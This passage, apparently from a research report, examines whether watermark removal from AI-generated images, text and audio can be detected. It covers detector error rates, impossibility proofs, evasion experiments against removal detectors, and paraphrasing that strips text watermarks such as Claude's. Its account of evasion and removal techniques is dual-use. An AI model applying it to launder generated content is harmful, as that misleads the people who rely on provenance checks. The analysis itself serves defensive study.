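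The existing detectors don't settle whether such a test is possible. Evennou and Kijak ran their removal methods only on watermarked pictures, and so did Yang and colleagues. Neither study shows how its detectors would respond to an unmarked photograph that had been through the same software. An investigator would need that comparison before telling a court that a watermark had been removed.

### Overwriting one watermark with another

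Adding a second watermark can erase the first and leave a valid watermark in its place. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* tested this by adding watermarks from six schemes to pictures already marked by one of eight, using two collections of pictures, for 96 combinations. Many pairs barely affected each other. But for the six schemes that mark finished pictures, the most damaging second watermark was usually one from the same scheme with a different message. This brought detection of three of them close to zero. A different scheme did the same to the two watermarks built into generation. The two most resistant watermarks remained detectable at least half the time.

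Overwriting also did less than half as much visual damage as the strongest regeneration attacks in the comparison. The verifier recovered the new message perfectly, except that accuracy dropped slightly for two of the six schemes when attacker and victim used the same one. Whoever marked the picture last could therefore present that watermark as proof of ownership.

Removal detectors may be poorly suited to catching overwriting, in which an attacker adds a second watermark. Evennou and Kijak trained their detector to treat watermarked pictures as clean, as did Yang and colleagues. A picture with a second watermark should look much like any other watermarked picture, so these detectors could easily pass it. Neither study tested overwriting, and neither did Goonatilake and Ateniese. A platform that runs a removal detector only when it finds no watermark might not examine such a picture at all.

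People can also overwrite a watermark without meaning to. Someone might generate a picture with one company's model and then edit it with another company's tool, which adds its own watermark. In the experiment, overwriting did the most damage when both marks came from the same scheme. That could happen with pictures that pass between Google's and OpenAI's tools, since both companies use SynthID. However, the experiment did not test SynthID, and its designers may have prevented such overwriting. If a second SynthID mark did overwrite the first, the picture would still be marked as AI-generated, but a verifier could name the wrong company as its source.

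### How often a flag would be right

Suppose one in every 1,000 pictures uploaded to a platform has been through a removal method. Then 100,000 uploads include 100 processed pictures and 99,900 clean ones. A detector that catches 99% of processed pictures with 1% false positives, like Goonatilake and Ateniese's separate detectors, flags 99 of the processed pictures and 999 of the clean ones. About 9% of its 1,098 flags are correct.

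At its stricter setting, the pooled detector catches about 82% of processed pictures, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a set of 100 processed pictures and 100,000 clean ones, it would flag about 82 processed pictures and 100 clean ones, so about 45% of its flags would be right. Compared with the looser setting, it would miss 17 more processed pictures but wrongly flag about 900 fewer clean ones.

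In general, if a share p of pictures has been through a removal method, and the detector has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

| Share of uploads that went through a removal method | Flags right, 99% detection and 1% false positives | Flags right, 82% detection and 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |
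| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row matches a real platform. At the stricter setting, about one upload in 44 would have to have been through a removal method for 95% of flags to be right. At the looser setting, it would have to be about one in six.

Checking for a watermark first, as Evennou and Kijak propose, makes a flag more likely to be right. If half of all uploads still have a readable watermark, but no removal outputs do, setting those uploads aside leaves about two removal outputs in every 1,000 remaining uploads. At the stricter setting, 62% of flags would then be right.

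These calculations assume that uploaded pictures resemble the clean pictures in the researchers' tests. Ordinary AI editing could make the results much worse. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 uploads are innocent AI edits. If the detector flagged 4% of them, the highest rate in Goonatilake and Ateniese's tests of light processing, it would add 80 false flags. Only about 32% of all flags at the stricter setting would then be correct. If it flagged half of the edits, the share of correct flags would fall to 7%. The 4% comes from a different threshold, so both cases are only illustrations, but they show that a small group of innocent users could account for most of the false alarms.

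### Penalties and human review

Evennou and Kijak describe a platform that penalises a user when it finds no watermark but does find traces of removal. If half of all uploads still had a readable watermark, as in the example above, about 38% of those penalties would fall on people who had not used a removal method, even at the stricter setting. Evennou and Kijak recognise the problem and recommend that platforms screening large numbers of pictures use the detector to select cases for a second review. Goonatilake and Ateniese call the scores screening signals and warn against treating them as proof of malicious removal.

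Evennou and Kijak consider the detector directly usable for a small number of prominent accounts, because there are fewer pictures to check. Checking fewer pictures produces fewer false flags, so a person can feasibly examine each one. But it doesn't make any single flag more reliable, because that depends on how common removal is among those accounts, and prominent people may be no more likely than others to remove watermarks.

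Penalties for whole accounts need even more care. If errors are independent, someone who posts 200 ordinary pictures has an 18% chance of at least one false flag at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an 87% chance at 1%. But the errors may well be correlated. A photographer who puts every picture through the same noise-reduction software could be falsely flagged repeatedly, and a platform that treated repeated flags as stronger evidence would become more confident, wrongly, that the photographer was removing watermarks.

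Human review helps only if the reviewer has evidence that the detector did not use. Looking at the picture again will rarely be enough, since removal outputs often look normal. A second detector trained on similar pictures may repeat the first one's mistakes. An earlier copy of the picture with its watermark intact would be far more useful. If a reviewer finds evidence that is 20 times as likely for a picture that went through a removal method as for one that didn't, and that evidence is independent of the detector's errors, the chance that the flag is right rises from 45% to 94%.

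An earlier copy with the watermark would also show that the picture once had one, which the trace alone may not show. But it wouldn't show that anyone meant to remove the watermark. Evidence of intent has to come from what the person did, such as repeatedly submitting altered versions of the picture to a verifier until it no longer detected the watermark.

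## Whether a remover could leave no trace

Detectors have caught at least some outputs of every removal method they were trained on, but that doesn't prove that every possible method leaves a trace. In theory, a remover can erase a watermark, keep the image close to the original and produce images that no detector can tell from clean ones, but nobody knows how to build such a remover for real images.

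### What the impossibility theorem proves

The best-known theoretical result on watermark removal is about output quality. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly lowering quality, and weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

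The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality, represented as a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how well picture y fits prompt x. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes, such as repainting a patch, each with a reasonable chance of not lowering the score. Enough of these changes must be able to turn any good picture into any other good picture, and the result must eventually stop depending on the starting picture.

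The attacker makes one random change after another and rejects any that would take the score below the original's. After enough steps, the picture is effectively a random draw from the good pictures the process can reach. The process doesn't use the watermark's key, so the final picture is unrelated to the key. A verifier with false-positive rate α accepts an unrelated picture with probability at most α, so it will probably find no watermark.

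The simpler version of the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about (1 − α)/2, where α is the verifier's false positive rate. With 10% false positives, that is 45%. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a later study of the theorem, attributes the factor of one half to targeting median quality. If the assumptions also hold for lower-quality pictures, the success rate approaches 1 − α.

The second assumption can fail when a prompt has only one acceptable answer, because the attacker then has nothing to change. But that answer couldn't carry a watermark anyway, since a watermarking system needs many acceptable outputs to choose among. A more practical doubt is how many steps the attack needs. The theorem ties this number to how long the process takes to stop depending on its starting point, which would be very hard to calculate for real images.

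Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on a small set of pictures. For Stable Signature, the average p-value rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059. A p-value of 0.059 means about 6% of unmarked pictures would match the watermark at least as well. GPT-4's comparisons of the pictures before and after the attack slightly favored the originals.

Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that the theorem doesn't address whether the final pictures resemble clean ones. Although the final picture doesn't depend on the key, it depends on the tool that made the changes. If an image generator has repainted every patch, a detector may recognise that generator's work. When Goonatilake and Ateniese ran this attack on 150 watermarked pictures, it removed the watermark from all of them, but their detector caught 149.

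Only 64 of the 150 stayed within the limit on visible change. The theorem allows the attacker to end up with a different picture, as long as it answers the prompt equally well. That would suit a student who needs any good essay, but a forger who has made a particular fake photograph usually wants to keep it.

### What a remover would have to match

Goonatilake and Ateniese define forensic stealth by how well an investigator can guess whether a picture is clean or a remover's output. In the formal version, the watermark's key is random, and the remover has to work without it. If a coin toss b decides which kind of picture the investigator sees, and b′ is the investigator's guess, the advantage is

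Adv = 2 · |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|.

For a remover to leave no trace, every practical test has to have a negligible advantage over guessing when it tries to detect the removal. In cryptography, "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the designer increases the security parameter n, which usually determines the key length.

If nobody can detect a watermark without its key, a program can trivially achieve perfect forensic stealth in this sense by returning the marked picture unchanged, which leaves the watermark in place.

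For such watermarks, if a remover doesn't use the key, its outputs from marked images must be indistinguishable from its outputs from clean ones. It is therefore stealthy if and only if its outputs from clean images still look like clean images. The attacker needs an edit that changes each image enough to destroy the watermark without changing the overall distribution of clean images.

The edit also has to preserve the content, so Goonatilake and Ateniese consider all the ordinary versions of one source picture, including resized, compressed and colour-adjusted copies. They ask the remover to produce the same kinds of version in roughly the same proportions. They measure the mismatch with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images.

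If that distance averages at most ε across source pictures, no test of a single image can flag removal outputs at a rate more than ε above its rate for ordinary images. With ε at 0.001, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images could catch at most 1.1% of removal outputs. But if a test combines 100 independent pictures from one account, the gap could be as much as ten percentage points.

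Finding one convincing picture is easier than matching a distribution. A program that always chose the most ordinary-looking version of each photograph could be detectable because its outputs would vary too little.

### A perfect remover on paper

Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that exact stealth is possible in an idealised model. They divide each picture into content s, which the remover must preserve, and detail c, which it may replace. In a photograph, the content might be the people and the layout of the scene, and the detail might be the fine grain.

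A clean picture has content s, drawn from a distribution P, and detail c, drawn from a distribution R_s that depends on s. Watermarking with key k keeps the distribution of content the same but draws the detail from a different distribution, M_{k,s}. The remover keeps s and replaces c with new detail c′ with probability T_s(c → c′).

The replacement rule T has to meet two requirements. Every replacement must keep the picture within the permitted amount of change. And when the rule is applied to watermarked detail, the results must follow the clean distribution:

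Σ_c M_{k,s}(c) · T_s(c → c′) = R_s(c′) for every c′.

The attacker doesn't know the key, so the same rule has to work for all of them.

The proof starts with the content, which follows P before removal and which the remover doesn't change. The second requirement ensures that the new detail follows R_s for any given content. The output therefore has content from P and detail from R_s, which is the definition of a clean picture in the model. No test can distinguish the distribution of outputs from that of clean pictures, even with unlimited computing power and the secret key, so the verifier accepts outputs only as often as it wrongly accepts clean pictures.

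Goonatilake and Ateniese use a toy model to show that such a rule can exist. In the model, the replaceable detail is a string of random bits. Suppose there are three bits, each is a fair coin toss in clean pictures, and changing them never alters the picture too much. A watermark sets them to 101. The remover replaces them with the results of three new coin tosses, so each of the eight possible strings appears one time in eight, as in clean pictures. A verifier looking for 101 accepts one output in eight, which is also its false-positive rate. A practical watermark would use many more bits to make chance matches rare.

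A remover that always wrote 000 would defeat the same verifier but leave an obvious trace. A detector would find 000 in every output, although it should appear in only one clean picture in eight.

### Why the toy model doesn't carry over to photographs

The coin-tossing remover works because the clean bits are independent and uniform. Suppose instead that neighbouring bits in clean pictures agree 90% of the time. Among 100 separate pairs of neighbours, about 90 would agree in a clean picture but only about 50 in a removal output, because coin tosses agree half the time. A detector would almost never confuse the two.

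Detail in real pictures has many such dependencies. Grain varies with brightness and the camera, and skin has a different texture from leaves. Stamm's JPEG disguise failed for a similar reason. Its noise matched each histogram but not the relations between the values.

Goonatilake and Ateniese say they don't know how to construct the replacement rule for Stable Diffusion or for the watermarks they tested. It would have to determine which content to preserve, learn how everything else naturally varies, and sample from that variation without changing the picture too much. The proposition assumes that someone can do all this efficiently. It shows that traces aren't logically inevitable, but not how hard they are to avoid.

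An attacker with such a sampler might not need to remove watermarks, because the same technology could probably give convincing detail to a fake picture made with a generator that adds no watermark.

### How much change an attacker needs

*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014), an older theoretical paper, studies how much an attacker must alter data from one source to make it look like data from another. It models this as a game in which a defender receives a sequence of symbols and decides whether it came from a normal source X or another source Y. The attacker starts with a sequence from Y and may change it by at most a fixed average amount per symbol.

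They define the security margin as the largest amount of change at which the defender can still reliably tell the sources apart as the sequences grow longer. They prove that it equals the Earth Mover Distance, which treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other:

margin = min E[d(Y, X)].

Here d is the distortion caused by changing one symbol into another. The minimum is over all pairings of symbols from Y with symbols from X that preserve both distributions. An attacker succeeds if the distortion they are allowed is at least the margin.

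Suppose the normal source produces 1s 70% of the time and the other source produces them 50% of the time. The attacker can turn two-fifths of the 0s into 1s, which changes 20% of all symbols and raises the share of 1s to 70%. The margin is therefore 0.2. Randomly flipping 20% of the symbols instead would leave the share of 1s at 50%, so the defender could still tell the sources apart. A remover likewise can't hide its work just by adding more noise.

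In this game, the defender's best strategy, whatever the attacker does, is to check how far the observed frequencies are from those of the normal source. The defender therefore doesn't need examples of attacks, unlike removal detectors, which learn what particular attacks look like. Barni and Tondi also prove that the margin stays the same if both players know the normal source only from a sample.

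The theory assumes that symbols are independent and that the defender looks only at how often each one occurs. Neither assumption suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels depend on each other and an analyst can measure that dependence. A margin calculated from brightness values alone is therefore a minimum, and an attacker may have to change the picture more to evade an analyst who also measures how pixels relate.

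*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) extends the theory to an attacker who can alter data from both sources. In the example, changing 10% of the symbols from each source would bring both to 60% 1s. If phone apps began rebuilding ordinary photographs with the models that removers use, clean images would similarly come to resemble removal outputs, without anyone planning it.

### Hidden messages with no statistical trace

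Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, offers a precedent for leaving no detectable trace. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) summarises Christian Cachin's 1998 definition, under which a system is ε-secure if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of ordinary and message-carrying files is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Böhme and Kirchner use the same measure to define reliable counter-forensics.

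Perfect security is possible in theory. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin construct codes whose message-carrying files have exactly the same distribution as ordinary files. This requirement generally reduces how much information a sender can hide, but not if the symbols of ordinary files are uniformly distributed and the distortion measure is suitably symmetric. Uniform random detail also makes Goonatilake and Ateniese's toy remover simple.

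Wang and Moulin's basic setup assumes independent symbols that all follow the same distribution. Cachin's definition assumes that the sender, the receiver and the adversary all know the distribution of ordinary files. This second assumption can be realistic when the files come from a generative model whose probabilities the sender can calculate. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so these constructions don't supply the missing sampler for them.

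### Attempts to evade the detectors

Goonatilake and Ateniese also tested attacks on the detectors. They altered 6,000 outputs from CtrlRegen+ to evade the detector for that method, and 99.97% evaded it. They then trained a new detector on the altered pictures, and it separated them from clean pictures perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

They repeated the experiment three more times, each time attacking the newest detector. The evasion rates were 0.35%, 0.63% and 1.38%. After each round, a new detector separated the altered pictures from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9998.

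The three low evasion rates are hard to interpret, because the attacker had full access to each new detector and still almost always failed. The retrained detectors may have learned a trace that small changes can't hide. Or their scores may have been so extreme for every picture that small changes barely affected them, which would have given the attacker's search little information about which changes helped. In that case, a better search might have succeeded.

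The experiment covered one removal method and four rounds. Goonatilake and Ateniese did not run the watermark verifier on the altered pictures, so the 99.97% measures evasion of the detector, not removal of the watermark. In a separate test, CtrlRegen+ had removed the watermark from only about two-thirds of marked pictures.

Several other attempts also left detectable traces. The table shows how many outputs stayed within the limit on visible change and the best score among four detectors. These tests did not include the verifier's verdict either.

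| Attempt | Within the limit on visible change | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing with an AI image editor | 67% | 0.937 |
| Altering pixels to evade one detector | 89% | 1.000 |
| Matching selected statistics of clean images | 64% | 1.000 |
| Regenerating with guidance to preserve structure | 0.5% | 0.996 |

The third attempt was meant to correct the combined statistic but moved it further from the clean value. The AI editor came closest to avoiding detection, with an AUROC of 0.937. That is still far from chance, but a detector with that score could miss many pictures at a strict threshold. Imitating ordinary editing may be a more promising way to hide removal than attacking a detector directly.

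In a more direct test of all three conditions, Goonatilake and Ateniese used two substitute detectors to guide a search for pictures that looked clean. The search did not use the watermark verifier or the detector reserved for the final test. It produced 30 pictures, all within the limit on visible change. The watermark was gone from 26 of them, but the final detector flagged all 26. It did not flag the other four, which still had their watermarks.

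Thirty attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The four pictures that escaped the detector were exactly the four that kept the watermark, which is more informative than the total. If escaping were unrelated to keeping the watermark, the chance of this match would be about 1 in 27,000. The most likely explanation is that those four had changed less than the others.

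That link may be specific to this search. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested only the final selections, so they can't tell whether the search never produced a suitable picture or produced one but didn't select it. They also note that the substitute detectors tested whether a picture looked like an attack in general, without comparing it to ordinary versions of the same picture.

### Who has the last move

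An attacker can test a picture on every available detector and release it only when it passes. After that, the defender can build new detectors, but the attacker can't change the copies already in circulation. Which advantage matters more depends on how long the deception has to last. A fake picture released two days before an election may need to go undetected only until the vote, while a forged photograph in a copyright case may face new tests for years.

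Defenders can retrain a detector quickly once they have examples of a removal method's output. Yang and colleagues needed only 100 outputs of a method to train a useful detector. But someone who develops a private method and releases five pictures gives investigators very little to learn from, and they may not know which five pictures to study. Until they obtain the tool or more of its outputs, they depend on detectors trained on other methods, which may not recognise the new method.

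The evidence can also weaken over time. Compression made UnMarker's trace much harder to detect, and the surviving copies of a picture may have been compressed several times before a new detector exists. To benefit from later detectors, a platform would have to keep the files as users first uploaded them.

Retraining can also help the attacker. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) studies an attacker who can tamper with part of the defender's sample of normal data. An attacker who controls half of the sample always wins, and a smaller share can be enough if the normal source and the attacker's source overlap. A platform that used unflagged uploads as examples of clean images would risk training its detector to accept the remover's outputs it had missed.

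A defender can make it harder for an attacker to test against the detector by keeping part of it secret. Barni and colleagues describe detectors that use a secret key to choose which features of a picture to examine. The key helped some older detectors resist attackers who knew how the rest of the detector worked. An attacker can still build a substitute detector, but success against the substitute may not carry over to the real one.

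None of these defences would work against a remover that matched the distribution of clean images exactly, because even a newly trained detector could not distinguish its output from clean images. Attackers may be able to get closer to such a match by training a generative network and a detector against each other. Barni and colleagues warned about this approach in 2018, when researchers had already used it to remove the traces of median filtering. Publishing a better removal detector may therefore also help attackers train better removers.

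## Removing watermarks from text and audio

The removal detectors described so far all work on images. Text and audio can also carry watermarks, and a program can remove them by rewriting the text or resynthesising the recording, much as regeneration removes them from a picture. It is less clear that this leaves a usable trace, especially in text, because a page of writing contains far less data than a picture and people often rewrite text for other reasons.

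### How word choice can carry a watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence the draw. In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, Google's SynthID watermark for text, the model draws two candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. The key and the few preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, effectively at random. The model writes the candidate with the higher number, or picks one at random if they tie.

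The winner has a 1 with probability 3/4 if the two candidates are different words, and 1/2 if the model drew the same word twice. If the candidates differ 40% of the time, then 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 60% of the chosen words have a 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its usual probability, so a reader sees nothing unusual.

The verifier uses the key to recompute the numbers and counts the 1s. In 200 words, unmarked text averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, and marked text averages 120. Unmarked text would reach 120 about once in 350 passages. In 800 words, marked text averages 480, which unmarked text would reach about once in 100 million passages.

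The watermark can be embedded only where the model has a real choice of words. In code or short factual answers, the two words drawn for the key to choose between are usually the same, so the key has no effect. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the verifier detected 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code it did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. The absence of a detectable watermark in a short passage is therefore poor evidence of removal, since the verifier would miss most marked 200-token passages even if nobody had altered them.

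### Claude's watermark and the first removal tools

According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed on its support pages in early August 2026 that new versions of Claude would watermark their text to comply with EU rules. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explained that the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that paraphrased, translated or very short passages may have no detectable watermark.

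Removal tools appeared within days of the first disclosure. On 13 August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody had verified that they worked as claimed and that many only stripped metadata or hidden characters. Anthropic says its watermark adds no hidden characters, so deleting them can't affect it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026), the most popular tool also rewrites the text, but with no guarantee that this removes the watermark.

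Outsiders have had little chance to test such claims, because Anthropic offers its verifier only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers. The restriction also makes removal harder, because most people who paraphrase Claude's text can't check whether they have changed enough to remove the watermark. By contrast, anyone can check an image for SynthID on Google's public website.

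### What paraphrasing does to the count

Because each word's number depends on the words before it, changing one word can also change the numbers of the next few. Suppose the rule uses the four preceding words and somebody replaces one word in five at random. A word is sure to keep its original number only if it and the four words before it are all unchanged, which happens 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. In the 200-word example, the average count falls from 120 to about 107. Unmarked text reaches 107 nearly one time in five, so a near miss here is almost no evidence of a removed watermark, although it can be revealing in a long image watermark. Real edits tend to come in clusters, which leaves more of the signal intact than random replacement does.

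In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) had a small language model paraphrase watermarked texts and kept only the versions that stayed close to the original meaning. Among texts whose watermark the verifier had originally detected, paraphrasing removed it in all 100 runs for one watermark, all 41 for another and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text. These 200 runs came from only 20 texts, because the verifiers had missed 70–83% of the watermarked texts before any paraphrasing. In a larger benchmark that they cite, moderate paraphrasing had a smaller effect, lowering detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%.

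The SynthID-Text verifier can also return "uncertain". In Tamim and Khan's tests, it did so for 80% of untouched watermarked texts, so this result would not reliably identify a partly removed watermark.

Some newer schemes put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences. *SAMark* (2026) describes these schemes as having the model reject candidate sentences until it produces one whose meaning falls within a permitted range. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning is more likely to preserve such a watermark.

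A rewrite can also add a watermark. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who asked Claude to paraphrase another company's watermarked text would probably replace one watermark with another, as can happen with images. Using a model that adds no watermark would avoid this.

### What a rewrite leaves behind

SynthID-Text has a setting that leaves the probabilities of any single response unchanged. In that setting, Goonatilake and Ateniese's argument about undetectable watermarks applies to text, so a trace could show at most that a program had paraphrased a passage, not that the passage had ever been watermarked.

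Most of the related research is about identifying disguised text as AI-written. Detectors of AI text check for phrasing typical of AI or for wording to which a language model assigns unusually high probability. Companies sell programs, often called humanisers, that rewrite AI text to evade these detectors. None of the studies below was designed to detect watermark removal.

*DAMAGE* (2025) is the closest to a removal detector because it trained its detector partly on humanised text, but it counts all AI-written text as positive, disguised or not. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four language models write texts and then rewrite their own output, with no attempt at evasion. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used 92 passages of US government prose, each with a human original, an AI draft and four humanised versions. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*,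 Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts, had an AI model rewrite them, and ran two commercial detectors before and after humanising. The table uses their results for abstracts from 2013–15.

| Study and detector | Texts | False positives | AI text detected before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAMAGE*, its own detector | Academic writing | 5% | 100% | 98% |
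| *DAMAGE*, a commercial detector | Academic writing | 5% | 99.7% | 60% |
| Perrone and Romano, best two detectors | News, stories and web pages | 1% | 91–94% | 78–83% |
| Wang and colleagues, best of five detectors | Government prose | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Karr and colleagues, first commercial detector | Abstracts | 0% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, second commercial detector | Abstracts | 0% | 56% | 4% |

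The second and last rows show results for the same company's detector, which caught 60% of humanised texts in one study and 4% in the other. Part of the gap is probably due to the threshold, since *DAMAGE* allowed 5% false positives, while Karr and colleagues used a fixed threshold that flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15. The studies also used different texts and may have used different humanisers.

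The 98% for *DAMAGE* suggests that training on disguised examples helps, as it did with disguised JPEGs. But one of the weaker detectors in Wang and colleagues' test had also been trained against a paraphrasing program and caught only 5% of the humanised passages. Even their best detector looks less useful at its ordinary threshold, where it called 24% of the human originals AI-written. They obtained the 57% by setting a stricter threshold on the same human texts they used for the test.

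Detection rates also depend on the kind of writing. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) detected 87% of humanised essays but only 46% of humanised scientific texts.

Rewriting text can replace one set of patterns with another, as regeneration does in images. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light paraphrasing by a small language model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, because the small model added its own patterns. A second, heavier round of rewriting lowered one detector's success rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

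Some evidence of a text's origin may outlast its watermark. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven models had written a passage. Paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 98.7% to 53.1%, still well above the 14% expected from guessing. Translating the passages into another language and back only cut it to 96.7%. Nemecek and colleagues report that word-choice watermarks don't survive translation, so a translated text could lose its watermark while its vocabulary still indicated which model wrote it.

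Humanising also changes a text in measurable ways. In Karr and colleagues' study, the average length rose from 180 to 229 words, and the share of words with at least ten letters fell from 18.4% to 13.8%. Vocabulary became less varied, though longer texts repeat more words anyway. An investigator who has only the humanised version can't measure these changes, and a long, plain abstract is weak evidence of humanising because many people write that way.

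Altered quotations may be more useful as evidence. Wang and colleagues found that an open humanising model reworded 12–14 of 18 quoted passages, most of them statements by named people, although it was instructed to leave quotations unchanged. An investigator could compare a suspicious quotation with the published original, but a mismatch could result from careless note-taking as well as automatic rewriting.

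### Human writing that someone has edited

A detector of rewriting would also have to handle text that people wrote themselves and asked an AI model to improve. Perrone and Romano's two best detectors found only 15–31% of such texts at 1% false positives, compared with 78–83% of AI texts that the same model had rewritten. Much of what they detected in the rewritten AI texts therefore probably came from the first draft. The comparison isn't exact, because the models changed the two kinds of text to different degrees.

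The commercial detectors in Karr and colleagues' study were much more sensitive to AI editing. They flagged 38–80% of human abstracts that an AI model had polished, depending on the detector and the period, but no more than about 4% of AI-rewritten texts that had been humanised. An author who openly used AI to improve a paragraph would thus be far more likely to be suspected than one who disguised a machine-written text. However, the polishing instructions asked the model to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, so the rates for polished abstracts may not apply to simple grammar correction.

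AI-edited text may not have a single recognisable style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and AI-generated writing, using 14 measures of style. Editing did not simply make human writing resemble a weaker version of AI writing. A detector trained on machine-written text could therefore miss edited text, and the traces of editing may vary with the user's request.

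*MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word. Its estimate rises when an AI model edits a text further, falls when a person edits AI text, and barely changes when one person edits another's writing. It scored 0.916 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy in sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. A detector of watermark removal would first need to make this distinction, but paraphrasing would count as AI editing whether it was done to remove a watermark or to change the style.

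Older detectors are unreliable even when only people edit the text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts before and after professional editing, using 135,389 pairs. On the texts from 2018–2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

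### Less room for a trace

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that digital images contain noise that people can't see, while text is a very compressed medium. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a removal method raises the frequency of some feature from 50% to 51%. In a 300-word text with one measurement per word, chance moves the frequency by about 2.9 percentage points, so the change is too small to detect. In a 512 × 512 image with one measurement for each of its 262,144 pixels, chance moves it by only about 0.1 points, so the change is easy to detect. The image's real advantage is smaller because neighbouring pixels depend on each other, but an analyst can also take many different measurements of each pixel.

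More text, such as a hundred articles from one account, would help an investigator, but it would not show why someone had rewritten the articles. *SAMark* notes that people often shorten or paraphrase AI drafts to suit a particular style or audience. Because most writers revise a draft, while few photographers pass a finished picture through a diffusion model several times, a removal trace is much more likely to have an innocent explanation in text than in images.

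### Speech rebuilt by a neural codec

Audio is closer to images than to text, because a recording contains many thousands of measurements per second and a watermark can change details that listeners don't notice. A neural codec compresses sound with one network and rebuilds it with another. The first network describes each short stretch of sound with entries from a learned list. Suppose a watermark raises a feature of the sound from 0.36 to 0.38. If 0.4 is the nearest entry to both values, the rebuilt sound is the same with or without the watermark.

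Strong compression leaves little room for inaudible signals. One second of speech, recorded as 16,000 samples of 16 bits each, takes up 256,000 bits, and a codec running at 1,500 bits per second keeps less than 1% of that. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) explains that codecs are designed to discard information listeners don't need, which is where watermark designers try to hide their signal. It reports that four established audio watermarks survive most conventional distortions but not resynthesis by a neural codec.

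*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) found that low-bit-rate codecs and neural networks that remove background noise reduced detection of every watermark tested in speech to near zero, at a 1% false-positive rate. Noise removal is a routine step in cleaning up a recorded interview, so a journalist could erase a watermark by accident.

One response is to put the watermark in the part of the sound that the codec keeps. *NeuMark* (2026) spreads a 16-bit message across a codec's description of speech, which is a rough approximation followed by successive corrections. It reports that the watermark survives resynthesis much better, but that greater robustness comes with lower fidelity to the original sound.

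These three studies measured whether watermarks survive and don't establish whether a detector could recognise the processing that removed them. A codec can only produce sounds that its second network can build from the learned entries, so a detector trained on its output might well find a pattern. But most current audio generators also use neural codecs, so newly generated speech could carry the same trace as speech whose watermark someone had removed. The detector would then have to distinguish one pass through a codec from two. Codec traces would be more informative in a recording that someone claims came straight from a microphone.

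## Layered provenance checks in practice

AI companies now add both signed metadata and a watermark to many of the images their models produce. A platform could also run two statistical tests, one for signs of watermark removal and one for AI-generated images. Together, these checks could detect an attempt to erase the watermark, but regenerating the image can defeat several of them at once.

### Signed metadata

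The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A tool that follows the standard writes a record, called a manifest, of how it made or edited an image. The manifest includes a hash, a short number computed from the image data. Any change to the data changes the hash. The toolmaker signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key and attaches the manifest to the file.

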